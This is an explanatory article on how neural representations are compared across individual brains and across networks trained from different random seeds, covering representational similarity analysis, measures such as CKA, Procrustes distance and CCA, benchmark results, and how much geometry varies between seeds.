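# Comparing neural representations across individuals and across random seeds: how much geometry varies and when two representations are functionally equivalent

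## What is being compared when two brains or two networks are compared?

Neuroscience, machine learning and the philosophy of mind all study how neural representations compare. Comparisons start from activity, which is the firing of neurons in a brain or the values of the units in an artificial neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Two people who look at the same photograph show different activity, and so do two copies of a network that began training from different random weights. Yet the people may name the same object, and the networks may choose the same label. Researchers want to know how large such differences are, where they come from, and when two different patterns of activity serve the same function.

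In this literature, a representation is the pattern of activity that one stimulus evokes across a population of neurons or units, treated as a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, picture it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where each coordinate is that neuron's activity. In brain imaging, the axes are usually voxels, small blocks of scanned tissue that each pool the activity of a great many neurons. A point is informative mainly through its position relative to the points for other stimuli.

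### From patterns to distances

An example in Calvo Garzón's *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* needs only three stimuli, A, B and C. A network with two units responds to them with the vectors (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The straight-line distance from A to B is √(30² + 30²), or about 42. From A to C it is 80, and from B to C it is √(50² + 30²), or about 58. These distances make up the representational geometry of the three stimuli, and the table that holds them is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM:

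| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 42 | 80 |
| B | 42 | 0 | 58 |
| C | 80 | 58 | 0 |

Now suppose a network has a single unit, which responds to A, B and C with 0, 50 and 100. We can't sensibly subtract its one-number vectors from the two-number vectors of the two-unit network, but each network has three distances, AB, AC and BC. These are 50, 100 and 50 for the one-unit network and 42, 80 and 58 for the two-unit network. To correlate the two lists, we first subtract each list's mean from its distances, which gives −16.7, 33.3, −16.7 and −18, 20, −2. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1000. Dividing by the square roots of the two sums of squares, 40.8 and 27.0, gives a correlation of about 0.91, where 1 would mean a perfect increasing linear relationship. Three distances are far too few to make that figure reliable, but *m* stimuli give *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, so the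 number grows quickly as stimuli are added.

This procedure is called representational similarity analysis, or RSA. In Kriegeskorte and Kievit's description, a researcher estimates the activity pattern for each stimulus, computes the dissimilarity of every pair to fill the RDM, and correlates that RDM with one from another brain region, person, species or model. Instead of straight-line distance, researchers often use one minus the correlation between two patterns, which disregards how strongly the region responds overall. Many studies also correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities rather than their raw values. To judge whether the correlation between RDMs exceeds chance, researchers shuffle the stimulus labels many times and recompute it each time.

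Working with distances deliberately discards some information. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole cloud of points doesn't alter any distances, and stretching it uniformly doesn't change the score either, because correlation ignores scale. A change that leaves the score the same is called an invariance of the measure, and other similarity measures have other invariances.

### Why units do not pair up

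Matching the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, and so on, is a more direct comparison, but it fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their units. For example, another two-unit network might respond to A, B and C with (0, 0), (30, 30) and (0, 80). Its units respond exactly as those of the earlier two-unit network do, but in the opposite order, and its RDM is identical. A unit-by-unit comparison would still show a large difference in the responses to C.

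Trained networks have this problem because training does not tie a unit's role to its position. Hidden units, which lie between input and output, can be reordered within their layer without changing the network's outputs, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Ten hidden units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Reordering one network's units to match another's would not always help, because one network may use a single unit to represent a distinction that another spreads over several.

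The solution a training run reaches depends partly on chance, which researchers control with the seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. The seed fixes the network's starting weights and sometimes also the order of the training examples. Each trained copy of a network is called an instance. Two instances of the same architecture that differ only in their seed can end up with quite different weights even when they perform equally well, as Townsend (2023) points out in *Representation in Neural Networks*. No generally accepted method exists for telling from two sets of weights whether they hold the same information, which is one reason researchers compare activity instead.

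Matching units across brains is at least as hard as matching them across networks trained from different seeds. People differ in how many neurons they have, how those neurons connect, and where a given region lies on the folded surface of the brain. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that comparing activity patterns directly requires first working out which voxel in one person corresponds to which in another, and that this generally takes a separate set of data. An RDM avoids this problem because its rows correspond to stimuli rather than voxels. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013) add in *Examining Similarity Structure* that the people compared can have different numbers of voxels, and that their brains don't need to be warped onto a common template first. However, both people must respond to the same stimuli, or at least to stimuli that can be matched.

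### A dispute about meaning

The practice of comparing networks by correlating distances began as a reply to a philosophical objection. In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that the brain represents things as positions in a state space, the space of its possible activity patterns, and that the closer two concepts lie in this space, the more similar their meanings are. For example, a face might be a point in a space whose axes stand for features such as nose width, and faces that look alike would lie close together.

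Two other philosophers, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, attacked this view in 1992. They argued that positions are comparable only within one space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. To ask whether two people's concepts of a dog occupy the same place, we would first have to show that the axes mean the same thing in both heads, which is again the problem of sameness of meaning. Two networks with different numbers of units and different weights have no axes in common. The theory therefore seemed to imply that no two people ever share a concept.

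In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) agreed that a representation gets its meaning from its relations with other representations, but denied that those relations are impossible to compare across individuals. In their view, the axes need not match as long as the distances between representations do. They supported this with experiments, which they developed further in a 2000 journal article, the source of the three-stimulus example above.

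Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of the light from each sample at wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. To imitate species with different sense organs, they encoded the samples in four ways. Three codes represented the readings as 12 decimal values, as 96 binary digits, or as "gaussian" bumps of activity, each spread over five units. The fourth, "sequential" code gave only the sample's serial number in the data set, which still held some information because the samples were listed colour by colour. For each code they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They then recorded the hidden units' response to every sample, computed the distances between responses for all 196,251 pairs of samples, and correlated each network's distances with every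 other network's.

Networks that shared an input code correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different codes all exceeded 0.8 for the decimal, binary and gaussian codes, and were somewhat lower when one of the two networks had learned from serial numbers. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a fuller decimal code and a variant of the serial-number code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. For networks with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both codes. The distances among the hidden patterns correlated only weakly with the distances among the inputs (0.232 for the decimal code and 0.333 for the serial numbers), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Ten more networks for each code, with five hidden units and different starting weights, had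 average correlations of 0.929 and 0.944 for the two codes.

The finding about starting weights looks solid on this task, and Townsend got similar figures when repeating all the experiments. The claim about different "species" is shakier. The decimal and gaussian codes were already almost the same, since the distances among their input patterns correlated at nearly 1. The binary code correlated with both at about 0.6, and only the serial numbers were very different from the rest. In the second experiment, networks trained on serial numbers correlated with the decimal-code networks at only about 0.3, a drop that Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

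A high correlation over all pairs may also reflect only that two networks learned the same categories. Any network that sorts colours correctly will tend to place two reds closer together than a red and a green. Suppose that two networks each collapsed every colour to a single point and set the five points equally far apart. Their distances would correlate perfectly because of the labels alone. Townsend found something close to this in networks that identified people from photographs, using one set of images of 10 people and another of 15. Among networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the correlation over all images averaged 0.83 for one set and 0.74 for the other. But when Townsend averaged the points belonging to each person and compared only the distances between those averages, the correlation was 0.07 in both sets. These smaller networks shared very little beyond grouping each person's photographs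 together. Networks with 80 hidden units did share the arrangement of the averages, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82.

### What the objection leaves open

Churchland treated the colour results as a decisive answer and revised his theory so that content depended on a point's position relative to other points and its causal links to the world, and no longer on the axes. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties, such as being hard or being alive. Two people might place rocks identically on scales of hardness, colour and weight, while one of them also believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. It is hard to maintain that they have the same concept of a rock. The example bears more on Churchland's own proposal, which fits a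 smaller space inside a larger one, than on the correlation of distances. But the general complaint, that showing two brain states are alike does not yet show that they mean the same thing, applies to both. That conclusion needs a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore could not find in Churchland.

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers can mostly set meaning aside, but another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is harder for them to ignore. In it, a certain pattern of activity in a group of neurons triggers flight. If the same neurons, with their connections to one another intact, were placed in a larger brain, exactly the same pattern could occur and trigger nothing, because its effect depends on which other neurons receive it. Distances within a population are therefore not enough to determine what the population does.

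Townsend discusses a more practical objection, which is that the method requires identical stimuli, whereas people learn the same concept from different examples. Comparing category averages partly solves this, since two individuals can each have an average for "dog" without having seen any of the same dogs.

### RSA in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem because brain recordings, behavioural measurements and computational models cannot be compared directly. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, introduced the comparison of RDMs to the field as a general way to relate the three, since each can yield an RDM for the same stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give the example of human inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects late in visual processing. Its RDM and the RDM of people's similarity judgements both separate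 animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgements also separate human from non-human and natural from man-made things, divisions that the brain region does not emphasise in the same way.

A shared format makes representations easy to compare, but the results may be misread. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that some contradictory findings about primate vision and deep neural networks may come from researchers taking similar RDMs to mean similar mechanisms. A low similarity score is also ambiguous. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that two categories can be distinguishable under many different geometries, so populations with different distances may still distinguish the same categories. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, hold that an ideal description of a brain region would be robust to individual differences that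 don't affect the computation. Applying that standard requires defining when two computations are the same, and the phrase "functionally equivalent" covers at least four such definitions.

Two systems may be equivalent in four senses. They may give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens in between. Their representations may be equivalent for a readout, a later stage that uses them to produce an output, if it could extract the same information from either, whether or not the rest of the system does so. Their parts may be interchangeable, as when the early layers of one network can be connected to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, a technique called stitching, and the combination still works. Or they may run the same algorithm, which requires that they reach their answers through the same intermediate steps.

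## How is the similarity of two representations measured?

Correlating RDMs is one of more than thirty ways to score the similarity of two representations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) survey these measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and list the invariances of each. They say a researcher should first decide which changes leave a representation equivalent to the original, then choose a measure invariant to exactly those changes. The decision depends on the case. Rotation usually seems harmless, but in some sets of word vectors one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation would destroy the axis's meaning.

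The formulas below use a table of responses *X* for one network and *Y* for the other, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Researchers normally centre these tables by subtracting each column's mean. *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖*X*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The example uses three small networks, A, B and C. Network B is A rotated by 45 degrees, and network C is A with its first unit's responses tripled.

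| Stimulus | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (3, 1) |

### Matching units

Some measures compare single units by their tuning curves, the responses of one unit to all the stimuli. One-to-one matching pairs every unit of one network with a different unit of the other so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible:

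score = max over pairings of (1/*N*) Σ corr(*x*ᵢ, partner of *x*ᵢ in *Y*)

A's first unit responds to the three stimuli with 1, 0, 1 and C's first unit with 3, 0, 3, so their correlation is 1. The second units of A and C are identical, so C's score is also 1. A's first unit correlates at 0.87 with B's first unit and at 0.5 with B's second. A's second unit correlates at −0.87 with B's first unit and at 0.5 with B's second. The best pairing matches first with first and second with second, so B's score is the average of 0.87 and 0.5, about 0.68.

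The same idea yields a distance, min ‖*X* − *YP*‖, where the minimum is over all reorderings *P* of *Y*'s columns. Researchers usually divide each centred table by its norm first. This removes differences in overall scale but not in the relative scale of the units, so C is now 0.46 from A instead of 0, and B is 0.77 from A. Large networks have too many orderings to try them all, but linear programming finds the best one efficiently.

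One-to-one matching requires equal numbers of units, which rules out most comparisons between brains and many between networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by treating the units as warehouses. Each of the *N*ₓ units in one network holds 1/*N*ₓ of some material, each of the *N*ᵧ units in the other needs 1/*N*ᵧ, and shipping costs more between units with less similar tuning curves. The cheapest plan may split a unit's supply. If two units supply three, for instance, each sender has 1/2 to give and each receiver takes 1/3, so at least one sender must serve two receivers. The soft matching distance is the square root of the total cost:

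*d* = √(min Σ *P*ᵢⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the amount shipped from unit *i* to unit *j*. For networks of equal size, this distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √*N*.

Matching each unit to the most similar unit in the other network, even if several units share a match, would be simpler but misleading, as Khosla and Williams show. Suppose that X and Y are three-unit networks with nothing in common, and that Z has six units, including a perfect match for every unit in X and Y. The simpler score is 0 between X and Y but 1 between each of them and Z, so a wide enough network looks similar to everything. Soft matching would give X and Z a correlation score of only 0.5, because it must also match X's units to the half of Z's units that correspond to Y.

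### Ignoring rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes distance allows any rotation or reflection of one network's cloud of points before measuring how far it lies from the other's:

*d* = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ = √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2*s*)

*Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections, and *s* is the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*. These values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The second form works when the networks differ in size. Hyperalignment, a method for aligning brain responses across people, uses the same fitting step. With both tables scaled to norm 1, B is at distance 0 from A, because rotating B back by 45 degrees reproduces A exactly. For C, *s* is 0.92, which gives a distance of 0.40.

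The angular shape metric is the angle whose cosine is *s*, which is 0 degrees for B and about 23 for C. Like Procrustes distance, it is a true metric. It is zero only if an allowed transformation turns one representation into the other, it is the same in both directions, and the distance from one network to another through a third is never shorter than the direct distance. These properties help researchers map many individuals at once. Another shape metric has a continuous setting that ranges from ignoring only rotation, shift and scale to ignoring every invertible linear map.

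RDM correlation is also unaffected by rotation if the RDMs use straight-line distances. A's three distances are 1.41, 1 and 1, and B's are the same, so their correlation is 1. C's are 3.16, 1 and 3, and their correlation with A's is about 0.56. If the distance is instead one minus the correlation between patterns, rotation can change the result, because the correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units, and rotation can change that mean.

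Machine-learning researchers often use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. For centred tables, its linear version is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Multiplying the two networks' tables of stimulus-by-stimulus dot products entry by entry and adding up the results gives the same number, so CKA compares how each network relates the stimuli to one another. Dividing by the denominator makes the score independent of each network's overall scale. B again scores 1, and C scores 5.56 / (1.05 × 6.20) = 0.85.

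CKA and RSA are closely related. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study a distance built from the same quantities as CKA in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They note that it is proportional to the distance between two RDMs of squared straight-line distances, after subtracting row and column means. C's CKA and RSA scores still differ widely, and squaring the distances would raise its RDM correlation only to 0.59. Most of the gap comes from the different centring and from the diagonal of the table, which CKA includes and RSA leaves out.

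### Ignoring linear maps

A linear map can stretch, shear and mix the axes as well as rotate them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one network's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most highly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain. The score is the mean of these correlations, (1/*N*) Σ *ρ*ᵢ, or the mean of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change the score, so B and C both score 1.

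Linear regression instead predicts each unit of one network from all the units of the other, and reports the share of variance that the prediction explains:

*R*² = 1 − min ‖*X* − *YW*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

*W* holds the fitted weights. B and C score 1 here too, but regression is asymmetric in two ways. First, a full representation may predict a partial one better than the reverse. If a network D had only A's first unit, A would predict D perfectly, while D would explain 62.5% of the variance in A. Second, an invertible linear map of the predictor *Y* doesn't affect the score, since the weights can undo it, but stretching the target *X* changes how much each of its units counts. If D predicts C instead of A, the explained share rises to 92.5%, only because the unit that D predicts perfectly accounts for more of the variance in C.

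Perfect scores are easy to get in this example because there are only three stimuli. After centring, three stimuli span at most two dimensions, so *any* two-unit network whose three points don't lie on a line would score 1 against A on both CCA and regression. With more stimuli, B and C would keep their scores, because exact linear maps relate them to A, but most other networks would not. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score for every representation of full rank. Some convolutional networks, a common type for images, have layers with more units than there are images in their whole training set.

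Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore linear maps. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because the next layer can absorb any such map into its weights without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that these maps affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the input varies most, so stretching the axes changes what a network learns. They also found that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. A measure that ignores linear maps would score two networks that share only these directions no higher than two that share only the directions in which activity varies least. Raghu and colleagues' argument is about what a finished network could compute if its next layer were adjusted, while Kornblith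 and colleagues' argument is about what training tends to produce.

### Comparing neighbours

Nearest-neighbour measures compare only the local arrangement of the stimuli. For each stimulus, a researcher lists its *k* closest neighbours in each network, counts those that appear in both lists, and divides by the number that appear in either. Averaging over stimuli gives the Jaccard similarity. A variant, mutual nearest neighbours, divides by *k* instead. If *k* is ten and the two lists for a stimulus share six neighbours, its Jaccard score is 6/14, or 0.43, and its mutual nearest neighbours score is 0.6.

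Any distortion that preserves the neighbour lists does not change these scores, even if it is curved and no linear map could undo it. Moving two well-separated clusters twice as far apart changes the RDM but not the lists. In the example, with *k* = 1 and straight-line distances, stimulus 3 is the nearest neighbour of stimuli 1 and 2 in both A and C, although stimuli 2 and 3 are three times as far apart in C. The lists differ only because stimuli 1 and 2 are equally close to stimulus 3 in A but not in C. Researchers often define closeness by the angle between patterns instead of distance, and then shifting all the points together can change the lists.

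### Why the measures do not form one scale

| Measure | Changes that leave it unaltered, besides shifts | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-to-one unit correlation | Reordering units, rescaling each unit separately | 0.68 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, norms set to 1 (0 is best) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0 | 0.40 |
| RDM correlation, straight-line distances | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.56 |
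| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.85 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either network | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predictor; rotation and overall scale of the target | 1 | 1 |

The measures can't be ranked from strict to lenient, because they order the representations in the example differently. Unit correlation puts C closer to A than B is, while RDM correlation and CKA put B closer. Rescaling single units doesn't change unit correlation, but mixing them can. Mixing units doesn't change RDM correlation or CKA if it amounts to a rotation, but rescaling them unevenly can.

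Some measures have a fixed order. The one-to-one matching distance between two tables is never smaller than the Procrustes distance, because every reordering of units is also a rotation or reflection (0.77 against 0 for B, and 0.46 against 0.40 for C). This order no longer holds when a measure also normalises each unit. Scores are also not comparable across measures. The same two networks may score 0.85 on one measure and 0.56 on another.

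### What similarity implies for a readout

These measures describe shape, but most researchers who use them care about what a representation lets the rest of the system do. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect the two. Suppose that a readout has to produce a certain number for each stimulus, and call the list of these targets *z*. It computes a weighted sum of the units, with weights *w* chosen to make the output agree with *z* as far as possible while keeping some cost low. If a table *G* describes the cost, the best weights produce the outputs *K*ₓ*z*, where

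*K*ₓ = (1/*M*) *X G*⁻¹ *X*ᵀ

and *M* is the number of stimuli. A readout from the other network produces *K*ᵧ*z* for the same task. Multiplying the two lists of outputs entry by entry and adding up the products measures their agreement. Harvey and colleagues then average over many random tasks in which the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The tasks drop out of the formula, and the average agreement equals the sum of the products of matching entries in *K*ₓ and *K*ᵧ.

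Different penalties turn this quantity into different known measures. Penalising large weights gives linear CKA after normalisation. Penalising strong output activity instead gives the mean squared CCA correlation. Penalising both gives a measure called GULP, in its distance form. In a nervous system, the penalty on weights would correspond to the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses, and the penalty on activity to the energy that firing uses.

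This explains why C scores 0.85 on CKA but 1 on CCA. C's first unit responds three times as strongly as A's, so a readout that must keep its weights small relies more on that unit, and its outputs differ from those of a readout from A. When only output activity is penalized, the weights can be any size, and the readout produces the same outputs from both networks. A CKA score below 1 therefore doesn't mean that one representation lacks information the other has. Any linear readout that works on A would work on C if its weights on the first unit were divided by three.

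Most random tasks would be useless to any animal or network, so two representations might agree on average over random tasks but disagree on the few that matter. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing specific tasks when a researcher has a hypothesis about them, and they also derive the best and worst agreement over all tasks. They link similarity to function by treating linear decoding as a stand-in for what a brain region or layer contributes, which they say may be imperfect.

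Procrustes distance is less closely related to decoding in this framework. When it is small, the average difference between the two readouts' outputs must also be small, provided that both representations have been normalised to suit the objective used to fit the readouts. A small average difference implies a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between *K*ₓ and *K*ᵧ is concentrated in a few dimensions. Harvey and colleagues measure this concentration with the participation ratio *R*, which is 1 when the difference lies in a single dimension and grows as it spreads over more. Under one natural normalisation, the average decoding distance cannot exceed 2/√*R*. If the difference spreads evenly over 100 dimensions, that limit is 0.2 however different the shapes are, because each random task depends on only a small part of the difference. A large Procrustes distance is therefore weak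 evidence that two high-dimensional representations would serve random linear readouts differently.

### Estimating similarity from samples

The formulas are defined for the responses of every unit to every relevant stimulus, but experiments provide only a sample of stimuli and, in brains, a small fraction of the neurons. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA and squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to samples is right on average in all cases. Corrections reduce the bias but often make estimates more variable. The ordinary CKA formula is biased partly because it compares some stimuli and neurons with themselves, which always produces agreement. This bias is one reason to compare scores with a chance level, which can rise with network size.

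The distance that Xiong and colleagues study, centered kernel distance, leaves out CKA's normalisation. Its square does have an unbiased estimator. Their bound on the estimate's variance depends on *ε* = 1/*M* + 1/*N*ₓ + 1/*N*ᵧ, where *M* is the number of sampled stimuli and the other terms refer to the neurons sampled from each system:

variance < constant × (*d*² *ε* + *ε*²)

Since *ε* is a sum, recording more neurons helps little when the number of stimuli is what limits accuracy, and vice versa. The complexity of the stimuli does not affect the rate at which the error shrinks, even though estimating a single neuron's tuning curve over varied stimuli such as natural images takes a number of stimuli that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which they vary. The theory held in simulations, trained networks and recordings from macaque visual cortex. However, the distance still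 ignores the same rotations as CKA, so being able to estimate it more accurately does not establish that it is the right distance to use.

### Testing the measures on known cases

To test similarity measures, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity they already know. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used each measure to match every layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. The correct match was the layer at the same depth. CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA 1.4% with mean correlations and 10.6% with mean squared correlations. But on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure did reasonably well, and one form of CCA was among the best.

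The depth test assumes that a good measure gives little weight to differences between seeds. A measure could pass by being insensitive to nearly everything, so *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) required measures to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) as well as to ignore changes that don't (specificity). The paper tested three measures on BERT, an early transformer for text. One was projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of the network's activity.

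Projection-weighted CCA failed on specificity because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA passed this test but failed on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer to tell positive from negative sentences had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached the threshold at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. CKA is less sensitive because its formula weights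 each component by its variance, so the smallest components hardly affect it even when a classifier relies on them.

In a larger test with 30,480 examples, Ding and colleagues checked whether greater distances between representations went with greater differences in performance. Procrustes distance, which earlier work had neglected, did consistently well. The measures sometimes predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, but on one set of models none of them did better than chance.

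Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Their benchmark has six tests:

- Do less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy?
- Do they go with larger differences in individual outputs?
- Can the measure separate networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random ones?
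- Can it separate networks that learned to rely on an artificial shortcut, planted in the training data, to different degrees?
- Can it separate networks trained with different amounts of augmentation, which means altering the training examples without changing their labels?
- Within one network, does similarity fall as layers lie further apart?

The first two tests use networks that differ only in their training seed, so they address functional equivalence most directly. For the second, Klabunde and colleagues compared the class probabilities that two networks assign to each input, and correlated the size of the difference with the dissimilarity of their last hidden layers. These are the rank correlations for one architecture and dataset in each domain, where 1 would mean that the measure orders the pairs of networks perfectly:

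| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE on Flickr) | Text (BERT on film reviews) | Images (ResNet18 on ImageNet100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| One-to-one unit correlation | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

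The best of the 24 measures reached correlations of only 0.63, 0.56 and 0.45 in the three cases. Differences in geometry between seeds therefore predict differences in behaviour to some extent, but not nearly well enough to replace comparing outputs directly. Differences in accuracy were even harder to predict. In BERT, their correlation was −0.06 with CKA and −0.14 with Procrustes distance. The correlations may be low partly because the final classifier, which turns the last hidden layer into an output, also varies with the seed.

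Results on the other tests depended heavily on the domain. In the image example, CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity all separated the shortcut groups perfectly. On the same test with BERT, no measure scored above 0.64 out of 1. Projection-weighted CCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly by their distance apart but almost entirely failed to order ResNet18's. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used, was the best overall choice for images, and Procrustes distance always ranked in the upper half.

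Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each table to norm 1. In the BERT example, the unscaled version scored 0.86 at telling apart networks trained on different proportions of random labels, and the scaled version scored 0.49. Scaling evidently removed information about the training that was present in the overall size of the activity.

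Later comparisons have not found a single best measure either. *ReSi* found that RSA did not stand out overall. But in *Measuring the Measures* (2025), which tested how well measures separate families of models, RSA did best, and both RSA and soft matching could even distinguish supervised from unsupervised versions of the same architecture. More flexible measures did worse. The two results are compatible because recognising a model's family and predicting how differently two seeds behave are separate tasks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which introduces measures that compare whole networks across many layers and tests them on ReSi, also reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

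## How much does geometry differ between networks trained from different seeds?

Laakso and Cottrell trained colour networks that had five hidden units and differed only in their starting weights. The networks' distances correlated at about 0.93. Deep image networks agree less. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten instances of All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. The instances saw the same photographs in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They were almost equally accurate on test images, scoring between 84.4% and 85.9%.

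Mehrer and colleagues then showed each instance 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and computed an RDM for every layer, using one minus the correlation between two patterns as the distance. They scored each of the 45 pairs of instances by representational consistency, the squared correlation between their RDMs. This measures how much of the variance in one set of distances the other accounts for. Squaring lowers the numbers, so the colour networks' correlation of 0.93 would be a consistency of about 86%.

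In the first layer, the ten instances had nearly the same geometry. Consistency then fell with depth and reached 44% in the last layer, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. In ten instances of a second architecture, All-CNN-7, consistency fell only to 71%. Ten instances of AlexNet, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, differed most in fc6, the first layer after the convolutions, where consistency was 62%. It rose back to 84% in AlexNet's penultimate layer, so the decline doesn't always continue to the end of the network.

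To judge the size of the effect, Mehrer and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights on non-overlapping sets of photographs of the same ten classes. This reduced consistency about as much as changing the starting weights did. In the later layers of All-CNN-C, neighbouring layers within one instance were more similar to each other than the same layer was across two instances. This is compatible with CKA's success in Kornblith and colleagues' depth test, because that test compared each layer only with the layers of the other network to find its closest match.

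### Class centres and single images

The training objective rewards a network for placing the classes where its final layer can tell them apart. It doesn't specify which classes are neighbours or where a particular photograph of a dog lies among the other dogs, so variation in either could produce the differences between instances. To separate the two, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the patterns for each class and compared only the 45 distances between the ten class centres. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the consistency of these distances was 0.88, against 0.44 for the distances between all single images.

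Averaging alone can't explain the gap. When Mehrer and colleagues grouped the images at random instead of by class, the group centres were less consistent than the class centres had been, with 95% of values between 0.14 and 0.81. When they kept only the distances between images of the same class, consistency fell with depth about as much as it had for the full RDM. They concluded that instances arrange the classes similarly and differ mainly in how they arrange the images within each class.

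Only about a tenth of the image pairs (49,500 of 499,500) belong to the same class. Variation within classes can still lower the consistency of the whole RDM, because moving an image within its cluster also changes its distance to every image in the other clusters.

This account doesn't explain why the class centres agree well, since the objective doesn't fix their positions either. They probably agree because some classes, such as cats and dogs, look alike, so any network trained on these photographs tends to place them close together. Townsend's small face-recognition networks showed the reverse pattern, with high agreement over all images and almost none between the averages for each person. This may be because photographs of ten or fifteen people have no such obvious grouping.

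Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, derive a general limit on how far two such representations can differ. Suppose that training fixes a network's outputs completely, and that the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*. Then a rotation, reflection or shift can bring the representations of any two optimal networks to within

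*ε* = *c* √(2*L* + *L*²) Δ

of each other, where *c* and Δ don't depend on the network. If *L* is 0, the later layers preserve distances exactly, so the outputs determine the geometry and *ε* is 0 too. The more the later layers distort distances, the more room there is for differences. Nelson and colleagues tested this with pairs of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained on handwritten digits. Limiting the distortion made the two representations more alike.

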